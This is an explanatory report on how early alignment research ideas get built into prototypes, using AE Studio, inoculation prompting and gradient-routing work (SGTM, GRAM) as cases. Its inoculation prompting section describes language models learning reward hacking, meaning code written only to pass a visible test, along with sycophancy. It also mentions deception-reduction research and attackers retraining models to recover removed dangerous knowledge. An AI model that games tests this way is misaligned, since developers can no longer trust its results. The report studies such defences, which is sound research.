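# Organisational models for turning early-stage alignment research into engineered prototypes

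## Why does an early alignment idea need someone else to build it?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when they cannot check that it does. Proposed methods usually begin as an argument, a theorem or a small experiment, and many come from people without engineers, such as a theorist working alone or a university group with a few students. To find out whether an early-stage idea holds up in a realistic system, someone has to build a prototype, meaning a working implementation made to test the idea rather than to serve users. The researcher who had the idea (the originator) and the people who implement it (the building team) may work side by side, or they may have different employers and speak once a week. Organisations have tried several such arrangements, but they have mostly published case histories and descriptions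 of their own work, so there is little evidence about which arrangement works best.

### One idea from argument to production

Inoculation prompting is a convenient example because it went from early idea to working prototype quickly and mostly in public. It addresses a common problem in training, which is that language models pick up flaws in the examples or rewards developers use to teach them. For instance, a model trained on code written only to pass one visible test learns to write such code, a habit researchers call reward hacking. Fixing the data is expensive and sometimes impossible, so inoculation prompting keeps the bad answers and changes the prompts to request the bad behaviour. The argument is that if the prompt asks for code that works only on the given test, a hacked solution follows the instructions, and training on it pushes the model less towards hacking in general. Developers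 then drop the request when the model goes into use, and most of the hacking should disappear.

Up to this point the idea costs one person's time, plus the time of colleagues willing to pick holes in it.

Two groups then ran small experiments, discovered they were testing the same thing, and published in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned (further trained) open models, mostly of two to eight billion parameters, on data with a known flaw. In one test they trained a seven-billion-parameter model only on hacked solutions. With two of the four inoculating instructions they tried, the model performed better after training than before. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the language C#, did much worse, so changing the prompt between training and use could not by itself explain the effect. The method was also fragile. In a test on sycophancy,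 the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit.

The paper's list of contributions gives an idea of the staffing at this stage. Of eleven authors, one ran the experiments in the four main settings, another worked out the theory and tested it, and three built an early proof of concept. The other six advised. Their affiliations included Anthropic, the safety nonprofit Redwood Research and MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors.

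The second group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), had no frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) among its affiliations. Its members came from two universities, a small nonprofit and the UK AI Security Institute. For their paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, they used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English and still often used capitals. Outsiders could run this experiment on a commercial model because the method changes only the training text, which the service lets customers supply. They could not have tested gradient routing this way, because it controls which parts of a neural network learn from which data, and testing it requires access to the training code.

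Work on this scale is cheap. The consultancy AE Studio and a nonprofit it founded run a fellowship for projects of about this size. AE Studio says the fellowship lasts eight weeks and gives each fellow a $12,000 stipend, rented computing, and a research manager who works with the team every day.

Neither group had applied the method to reinforcement learning, where it mattered most. Reward hacking is mainly a problem of this kind of training, in which a model tries things and receives a score, but Wichers and colleagues left it to future work. A realistic prototype needs a training run that resembles a developer's own, tasks on which the model can cheat, and engineers to keep it all running. In a paper with 22 authors, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built such a prototype, applying inoculation prompting to reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning.

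The last stage is a production model, one that a company offers to users. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The paper draws on risk reports that Anthropic published in February and April 2026. The first of those reports came about four months after the first papers.

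Few ideas are likely to be adopted this quickly. Inoculation prompting only requires changing some prompts, and two of the people advising Wichers and colleagues already worked at Anthropic. A researcher with a more invasive method and no contacts inside a lab will need much longer to get it adopted, and quite possibly never will.

The idea also needed more research after it reached production. Because the inoculating prompt is plain English, a user can type it, or something like it, and bring the bad behaviour back. Africa and Holmes, who work outside the frontier labs, tried replacing the prompt with an invented token (a unit of text in the model's vocabulary) that developers delete before release. They tested this on three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. On one task, the share of misaligned answers when a user typed the English prompt fell from 32% to 0.1%. The method failed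 against sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes recommend that developers adopt it or something close to it, but it has only been tested in small experiments, and only a developer can find out what it does in a full production run.

### What outsiders lack

Computing power is the most visible shortage and probably the easiest to fix, since anyone with a grant can rent it. Limited access to models is harder to fix. Open models are now large enough for outside researchers to run informative experiments on them, but the training pipeline of a production model stays within the company that owns it.

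Keeping a large training run going takes engineering skills that making a good alignment argument does not. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, commenting on the 2024 MATS interview study, wrote that one of the team's best-known papers would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. The commenter also said that a shortage of managers was likely to stall the team's growth, and that management was the most important role it was hiring for.

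A researcher working alone doesn't need a separate manager, but once five people work on a project, someone has to turn the idea into a plan, decide what to try first and notice when a line of work has failed. A research manager does this and also reports to the originator and the funders. AE Studio's advert for such a post, *Alignment Research Manager*, lists a salary of $180,000 to $240,000 a year. A small academic group would struggle to pay that much to someone who may never write a paper.

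An originator also cannot count on a grant to pay for building the idea. Funders of independent researchers told MATS in 2024 that they had plenty of talented applicants and would rather see proposals within a few established directions than many speculative new ones. The other option has traditionally been to start an organisation and recruit a team, which is how many small safety organisations began. The originator then has to raise funds and manage employees, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be good at either.

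### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The terms that people in the field now use for this division of labour come from MATS. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published in May 2024 by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, drew on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others to sort research talent into three types.

Connectors originate research agendas. They link theory to experiment and use their own model of the problem to choose what to test. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are the study's examples. Most connectors can run experiments themselves, but they often need a long time to produce anything useful. Iterators are strong experimentalists who work quickly, use each result to design the next test, and may have no single agenda of their own. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part in it, but they do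 their best work as managers and communicators, so they contribute mainly by helping other people produce more.

The types are loose, as the study notes, and experienced people tend not to fit just one. Still, the types match the roles in building a prototype fairly well. An originator is usually a Connector, a building team is mainly Iterators and engineers, and a research manager is an Amplifier.

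Safety teams at the big labs wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators most, while those with ten to thirty put Amplifiers first. Hardly anyone was looking for Connectors. When one interviewee was asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, they said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people already had ideas that were not. In the discussion below the study, a co-author described a typical wish list as fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors, and estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators.

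Several interviewees at growing organisations had also noticed that people with research vision seemed reluctant to compromise. They were hiring managers at the time, and chose people who worked well with others over people with strong views on strategy. If they are right, there is a case for putting different people in charge of the idea and the management of the project, even when funding is not a constraint. However, this is the impression of a handful of employers, and nobody has measured it.

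### Is capacity the bottleneck?

AE Studio has built a business model on lending its engineers to outside researchers, who don't have to hire or manage anyone. In *Alignment Scientist Engineer*, an undated job advert, the company tells applicants that good alignment ideas outnumber the people available to run them and that the field's real bottleneck "is capacity, not ideas". The advert is a recruiting pitch, and the company's offer makes sense only if this claim is true, so there is reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

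The history of inoculation prompting offers a little evidence that ideas of this sort are more common than the means to test them. Two groups arrived at the idea independently, and a third was working on a close relative at about the same time, but very few places could try such an idea in production training. The 2024 interviews point the same way, since interviewees described a backlog of experiments and were indifferent to new Connectors.

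But those interviews are weaker evidence than they look. MATS asked existing organisations whom they wanted to hire, and a small organisation that formed around its founder's idea has no vacancy for a second founder. One reader of the study compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. AE Studio's claim also depends on how many good ideas from outsiders remain unbuilt, and the labs' backlog is little evidence of that because it consisted of experiments the labs themselves wanted to run.

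In a later study, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and they described a scarcity of senior people able to supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, even where there is money to hire more. So organisations pick the few candidates who need almost no guidance, and they rely heavily on references from people they already trust. The skill interviewees found hardest to develop in others was research taste, meaning the ability to spot a promising direction and scope a project sensibly without constant help.

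Hiring engineers does not fix this shortage of capacity. If a supervisor has time for three programmers but manages ten, they will produce a good deal of work that nobody has properly thought about, however capable they are. Most of the technical organisations in the study expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, partly because they expected AI to take over more of the routine experimental work. If they are right, ideas will become easier to test, and good ones will be the scarce input. This forecast deserves only modest weight. It comes from people who do the hiring, but MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative result. One person conducted all the interviews, and MATS had not formally checked how its 2024 findings had held up.

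AE Studio also cites its own survey from spring 2024. On its website, it reports that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect current methods to be enough by the time artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work) arrives. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), published on 3 May, drew on about 125 respondents, almost all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. They generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve alignment and that current agendas covered the space of plausible approaches well.

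The sample included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18% of respondents said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Most were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years. AE Studio elsewhere calls them "top alignment researchers", which is too strong a description for people recruited through an open invitation on a forum. The result is also more than two and a half years old, and methods have changed since early 2024.

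Even taken at face value, the survey doesn't show whether the field lacks ideas or lacks people to build the ideas it already has. Either could explain why respondents doubt the current agendas and think they leave gaps. Berg and colleagues conclude that the field should both identify and pursue more of what AE Studio calls neglected approaches, plausible ideas that few people or funders are pursuing. That takes new ideas as well as builders. Yet the same respondents rated theoretical work as the least promising kind of research, and Berg and colleagues acknowledge that most neglected approaches would count as theoretical.

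The most defensible claim is narrower than AE Studio's. Organisations report more experiments than they can run, and they are short of people who can direct them. Nobody knows whether many good outside ideas are going to waste, because nobody has counted them and the only sure way to learn which ones are good is to build some.

### Four ways to supply what is missing

There are four main models for getting an originator's idea built. An outside engineering team, such as AE Studio's, builds the originator's vision while the originator keeps their own job. A public research agency can set a goal and pay several teams to pursue it. A focused research organisation (FRO) is a nonprofit with a fixed lifetime and a full-time team, set up to build one tool, dataset or technology for a field. A large laboratory can employ theorists and engineers together. OpenAI, for instance, advertises for an alignment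 team that publishes research and puts promising techniques into the AI models it deploys. These organisational models overlap in practice. For example, AE Studio also has a small exploratory project with DARPA, the US defence research agency.

| Model | Who employs the originator | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|
| Outside engineering team | The originator's existing employer, or nobody | The originator sets the direction; the building team's research manager runs the project day to day |
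| Agency programme | Usually a university, company or nonprofit with a contract or grant from the agency | An agency programme manager sets the goals and selects teams; each team leads its own research |
| Time-limited nonprofit | The nonprofit, often with the originator as a founder | The nonprofit's leader, within a goal agreed with funders at the start |
| Large integrated laboratory | The laboratory, which also employs the engineers | The laboratory's research leads and management |

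## How does a consultancy-style engineering team work for an outside researcher?

AE Studio is the best-documented outside engineering team in alignment, although it wrote nearly all of the documentation itself. Judd Rosenblatt founded the company in 2016 as a software consultancy that would take no investor money and spend its profits on causes he cared about. The first was brain-computer interfaces, which let a person communicate with a computer through brain signals. He hoped they would eventually make people clever enough to solve alignment.

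The company knew very little about these devices when it began. Rosenblatt recalled in a 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Biologically Inspired AI Alignment*, that a client who worked on ultrasound helped it get started, and that its first attempts were "sort of embarrassing". Its engineers later won a contest for models of brain recordings and worked for several leading hardware companies. But Rosenblatt and his colleagues came to think the technology was at least 30 years from speeding up alignment research, and they expected AGI much sooner. So they turned to alignment itself and planned to enter it the same way, as engineers who would do poor work at first and learn from experts.

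### The 2023 proposal

In December 2023 AE Studio published a list of ten neglected approaches to alignment. Most were research ideas, such as studying how the brain produces empathy and building something similar into AI, but the eighth was a way of organising other people's research. AE Studio expected most newcomers to alignment to struggle to produce anything useful, but it thought a few established researchers had far more good project ideas than they could pursue. It proposed to work with these researchers the way it already worked with clients, and have its senior engineers build the researchers' ideas. The engineers would not need a background in alignment, presumably because the researchers would supply that knowledge.

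If this worked, AE Studio hoped that other companies and nonprofits with technical staff would copy it, especially if funders offered grants to do so. It called the proposal a hypothesis it was still trying to validate. It also said that in 2022, before it took up alignment seriously, two of its engineers had won a best-paper award at a machine learning safety workshop, though neither had worked on alignment before. Their paper was about prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text a model reads. The award is some evidence that good engineers can pick up safety research quickly, but it doesn't show whether an originator can hand an idea over to them.

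By 2024, Rosenblatt considered the hypothesis proven. He told The Cognitive Revolution that year that engineers new to alignment were, if anything, more productive than the average alignment researcher, because they did technical work all day instead of reading. He gave no figures, and the interview covered only two alignment projects. One built on the work of Michael Graziano, a Princeton neuroscientist, and fits the proposal well. The other was self-other overlap, which trains a model to represent itself and other people in similar ways to make it less likely to deceive them. Rosenblatt said this idea also came from an individual the company then helped, but by 2025 AE Studio listed the project's lead researcher, Marc Carauleanu, as a team member. Graziano's project was therefore the only clear example of engineers building an idea for someone who stayed outside the company.

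### The team in 2026

The alignment team has grown quickly since then. The 2025 version of AE Studio's alignment website listed ten people, including Rosenblatt. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in an outside directory of safety research, put the effort at the equivalent of 15 full-time staff and described it partly as "working with theorists who could use engineers". In its 2026 adverts, AE Studio says it has 25 researchers in a company of 160. By November 2026, its staff page listed 26 alignment researchers, two alignment engineers and seven research managers. Some of the company's data scientists also work on alignment, so this count is approximate.

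AE Studio has also changed how it staffs alignment projects. In an older advert, it offered data scientists the chance to do alignment research between client projects, and said it might give priority to a project that looked particularly promising. This arrangement is risky for an originator, because the engineers could leave whenever a paying client turned up. The company now hires people specifically for alignment, but it tells applicants on its careers page that many staff do both client work and alignment research, and that they might join a client's team for a few weeks or "spend a quarter on an alignment research agenda".

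AE Studio still recruits from well outside the field. According to the company, its alignment researchers include people who previously designed auction rules at Apple, worked on language understanding for Amazon's Alexa or studied the control of wind farms. Several others came through LASR Labs, Pivotal Research or SPAR, programmes that give people a first research project in AI safety. In its current advert, AE Studio asks for experience in machine learning research, alignment research or both. The 2023 idea of using senior engineers with no alignment background describes part of the team, but the company no longer depends on it.

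### The originator as client

In AE Studio's consulting work, the client is the "product owner", a software development term for the person who decides what a product should do. AE Studio's staff build the product and manage the work. Rosenblatt told The Cognitive Revolution that the same division of labour suited researchers with neglected ideas. The researcher hires and manages nobody, and AE Studio now promises that they will need to talk to the team only once a week. A professor or lab employee could fit that in around a full-time job, which is the main attraction of the model.

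AE Studio is less consistent about how much the originator decides. In one advert it says that outside researchers "provide the vision" and its own staff make the ideas a reality. In the same advert it seeks researchers who are comfortable guiding the direction of the work alongside those collaborators, and in another it offers "real autonomy". Setting the vision and carrying it out are hard to separate in practice. A team that sees the originator once a week will make dozens of seemingly small research decisions between meetings, and some of them will turn out to be important.

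A consulting client pays for the work and can take it elsewhere. An originator can refuse to give their time or put their name on the paper, but apparently does not pay, at least where a charity funds the project, and so probably has less influence over the team than a client would. This is an inference from how the company describes its funding, since its terms with originators are not public.

### A project from first contact to publication

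Following a whole project means piecing it together from adverts, the 2024 interview and the papers published at the end. Some steps are well documented, but others have to be guessed.

How AE Studio finds outside ideas is documented, and has changed over time. In 2023 it announced a contest with small prizes for plausible neglected ideas, and invited entries from people who had no time to pursue their own. A year later Rosenblatt told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted to search systematically for people with strange ideas whom nobody listened to because they explained themselves badly. He said the company had years of practice in guessing which clients would succeed and judged originators of ideas in much the same way, looking for people with a strong hunch that others had rejected for silly reasons. By 2026 AE Studio was pitching to top researchers in Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI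 and the larger alignment organisations who have promising ideas they can't get to. These researchers have credentials and colleagues, and are much easier to vet than strangers on the internet.

The next step is to turn the idea into a question that an experiment can answer. Graziano's project is the best illustration. His attention schema theory proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and that this model accounts for our belief that we are conscious. An engineer can't test that directly on a neural network. The question the team eventually settled on was what happens when a network has to predict its own internal activity while doing an ordinary task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The team added one extra output layer to make the prediction and added the prediction error to the normal training loss. Mike Vaiana, the company's research director, told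 The Cognitive Revolution that an undergraduate could implement it. (The networks became simpler and did the task as well as before.)

The team made many failed attempts before arriving at something so simple. Vaiana said that many of the first things they tried were wrong, and that they had to reframe the problem and think hard about how to run the experiments. He and Rosenblatt concluded that a strong hunch is worth sticking with in a field that has little theory for ruling out bad ideas. They did not say who reframed the problem. The model worked as described if Graziano did it in weekly conversations, but if the engineers did it, they were doing a good part of the originator's job.

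Roadmaps and milestones are a documented part of the research manager's job, but what they contain has to be inferred. A finished paper offers some clues. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a version of gradient routing that confines dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can remove. It reports experiments on a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, then on an 800-million-parameter model trained on web text, code and scientific papers, and then on seven models of up to five billion parameters. The cost and realism rise at each step, and a sensible manager would decide after each one whether the next was worth paying for. But the team may well have worked in a different order from the one in the paper.

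While experiments are running, the company seems to keep to a weekly rhythm. On client projects, AE Studio expects working software every Friday. Its research staff have to produce an answer to a question or a result they can show. According to the careers page, "If you can't show it, it didn't happen." The team probably brings these results to its weekly conversation with the originator, although the company doesn't describe the meetings. The rule should make it hard for a project to drift for months without anyone noticing. It could also push people towards experiments that give an answer by Friday, although some alignment questions need a longer training run or a fortnight of thinking with nothing to show.

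Publication is the easiest step to check. The paper by Roland and colleagues has eleven authors, of whom eight work at AE Studio, two at Anthropic and one independently. The three lead authors, who contributed equally, are all from AE Studio, and the last author is Alex Cloud of Anthropic, who had worked on gradient routing before. Academic papers often list the people who did most of the experiments first and the senior researcher last. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and Anthropic published a version on its Alignment Science Blog in July 2026. In a newsletter, *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, AE Studio also pointed readers to public code and a podcast episode in which its researchers explain the work.

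The two organisations describe the same project slightly differently. On AE Studio's page, Roland and colleagues say the work took place "at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic", while Anthropic presents it as its own new research, "carried out with collaborators at AE Studio". Neither description is wrong, but the difference suggests that credit could become awkward when an idea and its implementation come from different employers. Anthropic's announcement confirms from the originator's side that the collaboration took place. An originator's frank account of the weekly meetings, and of how often the team misunderstood the idea, would be much more useful.

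### What the research manager does

AE Studio describes its research manager as the person who makes the model "actually run". The job description makes the manager responsible for a project from beginning to end. The manager turns an abstract idea into a roadmap, defines the milestones and keeps the engineers from getting stuck. They also keep the company's leadership, the outside collaborators and the funders informed of progress. A project may involve several research partners and more than one grant, so this could easily fill much of the week.

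Beyond administration, AE Studio expects the manager to step in when something needs testing or checking, and to spot dead ends early so that the team can work on something more promising. The technical requirement is fairly modest. Applicants need to know enough about AI to follow a complex project and "ask the right questions". AE Studio also looks for experience managing complicated technical projects and an ability to translate between engineers, researchers, clients and funders.

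The seven managers whom AE Studio listed in November 2026 have varied backgrounds. One supported fellows at MATS, and another had done interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) and managed research elsewhere. The others include a former data science director at Meta, a physicist who led research at a US Army laboratory, a designer of core gameplay for an *Assassin's Creed* game and a man with master's degrees in philosophy and chaplaincy. AE Studio also listed 26 researchers, or roughly four per manager, which is fewer than the five to ten that the MATS co-author estimated.

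A high ratio makes sense if the managers do work that an originator would otherwise do. Keeping a schedule and writing reports are ordinary management skills, and someone from the games industry may be better at them than most scientists. But a high ratio also relies on managers to recognise dead ends, which is the hardest part of the job because it takes research taste, and that is much harder to teach. Graziano's project must have looked like a dead end several times before it worked. A manager new to alignment will need help with such decisions, and the originator is the obvious person to ask.

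### The AI Alignment Foundation

AE Studio now runs much of its alignment work through a charity. The AI Alignment Foundation is a US nonprofit that the company founded to support research directions which it thinks normal funding overlooks. It lists four active projects:

- Gradient routing, including the GRAM work with Anthropic.
- Self-other overlap, the method for making models less inclined to deceive.
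- Endogenous steering resistance, the tendency of some models to get back on track partway through an answer after researchers have deliberately disturbed their internal activity.
- Self-interpretation adapters, small trained add-ons that help a model describe its own internal activity in words.

The foundation and the company overlap heavily. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, lists the first three of these projects as AE Studio's own research, along with work on systems of several AI agents. For GRAM, AE Studio's staff did the work and the foundation paid for it. Roughly, the company employs the building team and the foundation collects the money for it from the company's profits and outside donors. The foundation also makes grants to independent researchers and offers them fiscal sponsorship, which lets a project without charitable status receive donations.

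This is a change from 2024, when Rosenblatt told The Cognitive Revolution that the alignment work ran entirely on the company's profits and had taken no external funding. The AI Alignment Foundation now names the UK AI Security Institute, the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic among its funders. A nonprofit suits such funding better than a consultancy does. Outside funding also means that one organisation can have several roles. Anthropic employs two of GRAM's authors, gives money to the foundation that funded the project and, according to AE Studio's newsletter, supplied computing power for it.

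### Who else offers this?

AE Studio also does ordinary contract engineering for alignment organisations that pay. Its first such client was Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, and AE Studio dates the work to 2024. Vaiana told The Cognitive Revolution that one AE Studio developer worked on Goodfire's user interface and similar tasks, while a data scientist worked on scaling up the service. It had to handle hundreds or thousands of simultaneous users and also return information about the model's internal features, which existing software could not do without modification. Goodfire had its own scientists and product, and it bought skills it was short of. This is much easier than building an originator's idea, because the client already knows what the finished work should do.

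Other organisations provide only one kind of support. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, for example, offers outside researchers free use of 80 A100s, a type of chip for training AI models. That may be all a researcher needs if they can write and run their own experiments, but a theorist with no engineers would have little use for it.

Despite the hope that other firms would copy the full model, AE Studio is still the only prominent example three years later. Rosenblatt was still encouraging imitators in 2024, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that people should start consultancies to do "other people's alignment", and that such a firm could eventually develop its own ideas. Ownership is a likely obstacle, because Rosenblatt has no investors and can put the profits where he likes, while the owners of most consultancies expect to keep them. A consultancy whose owners keep the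 profits would need someone else to pay for the work, which is presumably why AE Studio mentioned grants in its original proposal.

### Which ideas suit the model

Graziano's idea and gradient routing are very different but have similar practical advantages. Both can be tested by changing how a network is trained and then taking measurements that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so engineers can check for themselves that an experiment has run properly. They can also start small. Graziano's project used standard sets of images and film reviews, and the smallest GRAM experiment used a model that a university group could afford to train. Neither project needed access to a production model. Vaiana told The Cognitive Revolution that the company also considers whether a frontier lab could plausibly adopt a method. He liked self-other overlap partly because it can be used without first understanding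 the inside of the network.

An idea suits this arrangement less well when its central concept is still unsettled. Self-other overlap has some of this problem. The team fine-tuned language models on pairs of short texts, one about the model itself and one about someone else, and critics asked whether such prompts capture a model's representation of itself. Vaiana accepted that a lot of work remained on this. Engineering can't answer the question, because someone has to decide what would count as a representation of the self, and the person who had the idea is best placed to do that. This may be partly why the project's lead researcher was on the staff, where the engineers could ask him every day, though with so few projects to go on, that is only a guess.

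Pure theory is a poor fit because there is nothing to build until it makes a prediction about a real system. Ideas that only make sense inside a frontier lab's production training are difficult too, since even an originator who works at the lab may not be allowed to share its training pipeline with an outside team. Roland and colleagues used Anthropic's computing power to scale GRAM up to five billion parameters. They acknowledge that they don't know whether it would work at the scale of a frontier model, and that adding it to a production system could be difficult.

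## What happened to two ideas that were built this way?

Gradient routing and self-other overlap both became working prototypes at AE Studio, and the published results show how far each project got. AE Studio's own staff developed self-other overlap, but two other teams had worked on gradient routing before AE Studio did.

### How gradient routing works

A language model trains by predicting the next word of a text. After each prediction, the training software calculates how to change every parameter (an adjustable number in the network) to make the prediction slightly better. These corrections are called gradients. Normally every example adjusts every parameter, so what the model learns about a subject such as virology is spread through the whole network, and a developer who later wants to remove it can't tell which parts to delete.

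Developers already have two ways around this. They can filter the unwanted texts out of the training data, but filters miss some documents, and a company that wants several versions of a model has to train each one separately. They can also train the finished model to do badly on the subject, which is known as unlearning, but a small amount of further training usually brings the knowledge back.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling where the knowledge goes while the model is still learning. They give each piece of data a mask, which determines which parts of the network can learn from it. In ordinary training, the correction at any point v in the network is a sum over all the points u that v feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α, which depends on the example:

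correction at v = sum over u of [ α(v,u) × correction at u × effect of v on u ]

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the correction along that path. The masks affect only learning, so the network can still use all its parts to make the prediction. If training on virology texts can adjust only one small block of the network, knowledge of virology should collect there, and the developer can delete the block after training.

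Cloud and colleagues argue that their method has an advantage over simply leaving out the labelled virology texts, because it also affects related texts that nobody labelled. They call this effect absorption. Once the block has learned from the labelled texts, the model also uses it when reading the unlabelled ones. The model then makes smaller errors on those texts, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In one test, the team trained a model of 303 million parameters and sent corrections for the word "California" to a single position in its internal activity. That position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the team had routed none of them.

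### The first two teams

The 2024 work came out of the mentoring programme MATS, where Alex Turner mentored its four core contributors. MATS, the Long Term Future Fund and Manifund, a platform for small grants, funded the work. A grant from the researcher Neel Nanda let the team run experiments on larger models. The contributors thanked Bryce Woodworth for help with planning and team dynamics, which is a good part of a research manager's job at AE Studio.

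In its main test of removal, the gradient routing team trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove everything the model learned from stories about forests and trees. When all of those stories were labelled, filtering them out of the training data worked at least as well as gradient routing. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as the team routed more data.

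They then tried a model of 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 words related to virology. Deleting the block at first hurt the model's predictions on ordinary web text even more than on biology text, so the team had to repair the model with a little more training. After the repair and a deliberate attempt to bring the knowledge back, the prediction error was 0.182 above its original level on biology text and 0.032 above it on web text. This was encouraging for a first attempt, but a method that damages the whole model and then needs a repair is far from ready for developers to use. The results also depended heavily on which data the team routed, and where.

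Anthropic hosted the next project through its Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) called their version selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Igor Shilov was a fellow and also listed an affiliation with Imperial College London. Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, both core contributors to the first paper, had joined Anthropic by then, and two other Anthropic researchers supervised the project.

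SGTM fixes two weaknesses of the 2024 version, which blocked corrections partway through the network. This also changed the corrections for everything further back, and some of the unwanted knowledge still got into other parts. SGTM calculates all the corrections normally, then discards those for the general-purpose parameters. It also switches off the dedicated block during training on some of the ordinary text, so that the model learns to work without it.

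To measure how well this contained the knowledge, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the block, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

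Shilov and colleagues got similar results on a more realistic problem, removing knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, SGTM removed more biology than either of two data filters. An attacker needed 350 steps of retraining to recover the lost biology, the same as with the stricter filter, compared with 50 for a standard unlearning method. SGTM slowed general learning by about 5 or 6%. They described the work as a proof of concept, since their models were tiny by commercial standards and neither Spanish nor Wikipedia's biology articles are dangerous.

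In their acknowledgements, they thanked five AE Studio researchers for sharing early results. So AE Studio's project must have been under way by December 2025, and the two teams were in contact while both were working.

### GRAM

AE Studio's version gives each specialist subject its own removable module. Roland and colleagues start with a standard network and add a small module for each subject to every layer, next to a much larger core that is always on. When the model reads a virology text, it uses both the core and the virology module to predict. The virology module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. During general text, the training software occasionally switches on a module at random, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

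The team scored models by their "compute ratio", which compares them with a baseline model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means a model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through its training. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and low for subjects that were removed. It won't reach zero in practice, because anyone who knows English can guess some of the words in a virology paper.

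In the experiment on children's stories, the 26-million-parameter model had separate modules for four of the 48 topics. Its ratios were 0.95 on the topics it kept and 0.94 on general stories. Separately trained, filtered models scored 0.96 on both. The team later used 20 modules, and the method still worked, although removal was slightly less complete.

The 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The team compared five configurations, one with all four modules off and four with a single module on. Filtering required a separate model for each configuration, so GRAM needed only a fifth as much training. It performed similarly to the filtered models on both retained and removed subjects. It also resisted retraining by an attacker about as well, though the test assumed the attacker had only a small amount of data.

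The scaling experiment used seven models, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size, and the ratio on the removed subject fell as models grew. But Roland and colleagues point out that the ratio is relative to a baseline that also improves, and that in absolute terms the bigger models are still better at the subjects they are supposed to have lost. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, and the 5-billion-parameter model produced an odd result on retained virology, which the team attributed to its settings.

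A much simpler method, LoRA, did about as well as GRAM. LoRA is a widely used technique from 2021 that trains small add-ons for a model while leaving the model itself unchanged. The team trained a base model on filtered data, then added one LoRA adapter for each specialist subject. This took about the same resources as GRAM and matched it closely in the main tests and at every size. Roland and colleagues note that their set-up favoured LoRA because it used little specialist data and went through it only once.

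GRAM did better in two further tests. Its performance on virology held steady with all four modules on, while LoRA's fell when several adapters were on together. When the team removed half of the labels from the training data, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. This is another effect of absorption, and it may be the best reason to prefer GRAM, because real training data never has complete labels. But the team removed the labels at random, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when a classifier misses particular kinds of document, as a real one would tend to do.

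GRAM has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that "we're not sure it ever will be." Nobody knows how the later training that turns a model into an assistant would affect GRAM's modules. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too mixed up with ordinary science for any method to separate the two. A reader of the LessWrong version of Roland and colleagues' post worried that a capable enough model could work out the missing knowledge itself. The reply was that data filtering has the same problem, and that a company could still watch for users who feed a model large amounts of virology.

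| Paper | Who did the work | Computing support | Language models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues, 2024 | Four MATS participants and their mentor | Grants, including one for larger models | 28 million to 0.7 billion parameters | Removed more than filtering when labels were missing, but harmed general performance |
| Shilov and colleagues, 2025 | An Anthropic fellow, with Anthropic staff and others | Anthropic Fellows Program | 8 to 254 million | Better trade-off than filtering, for about 5 or 6% more computing |
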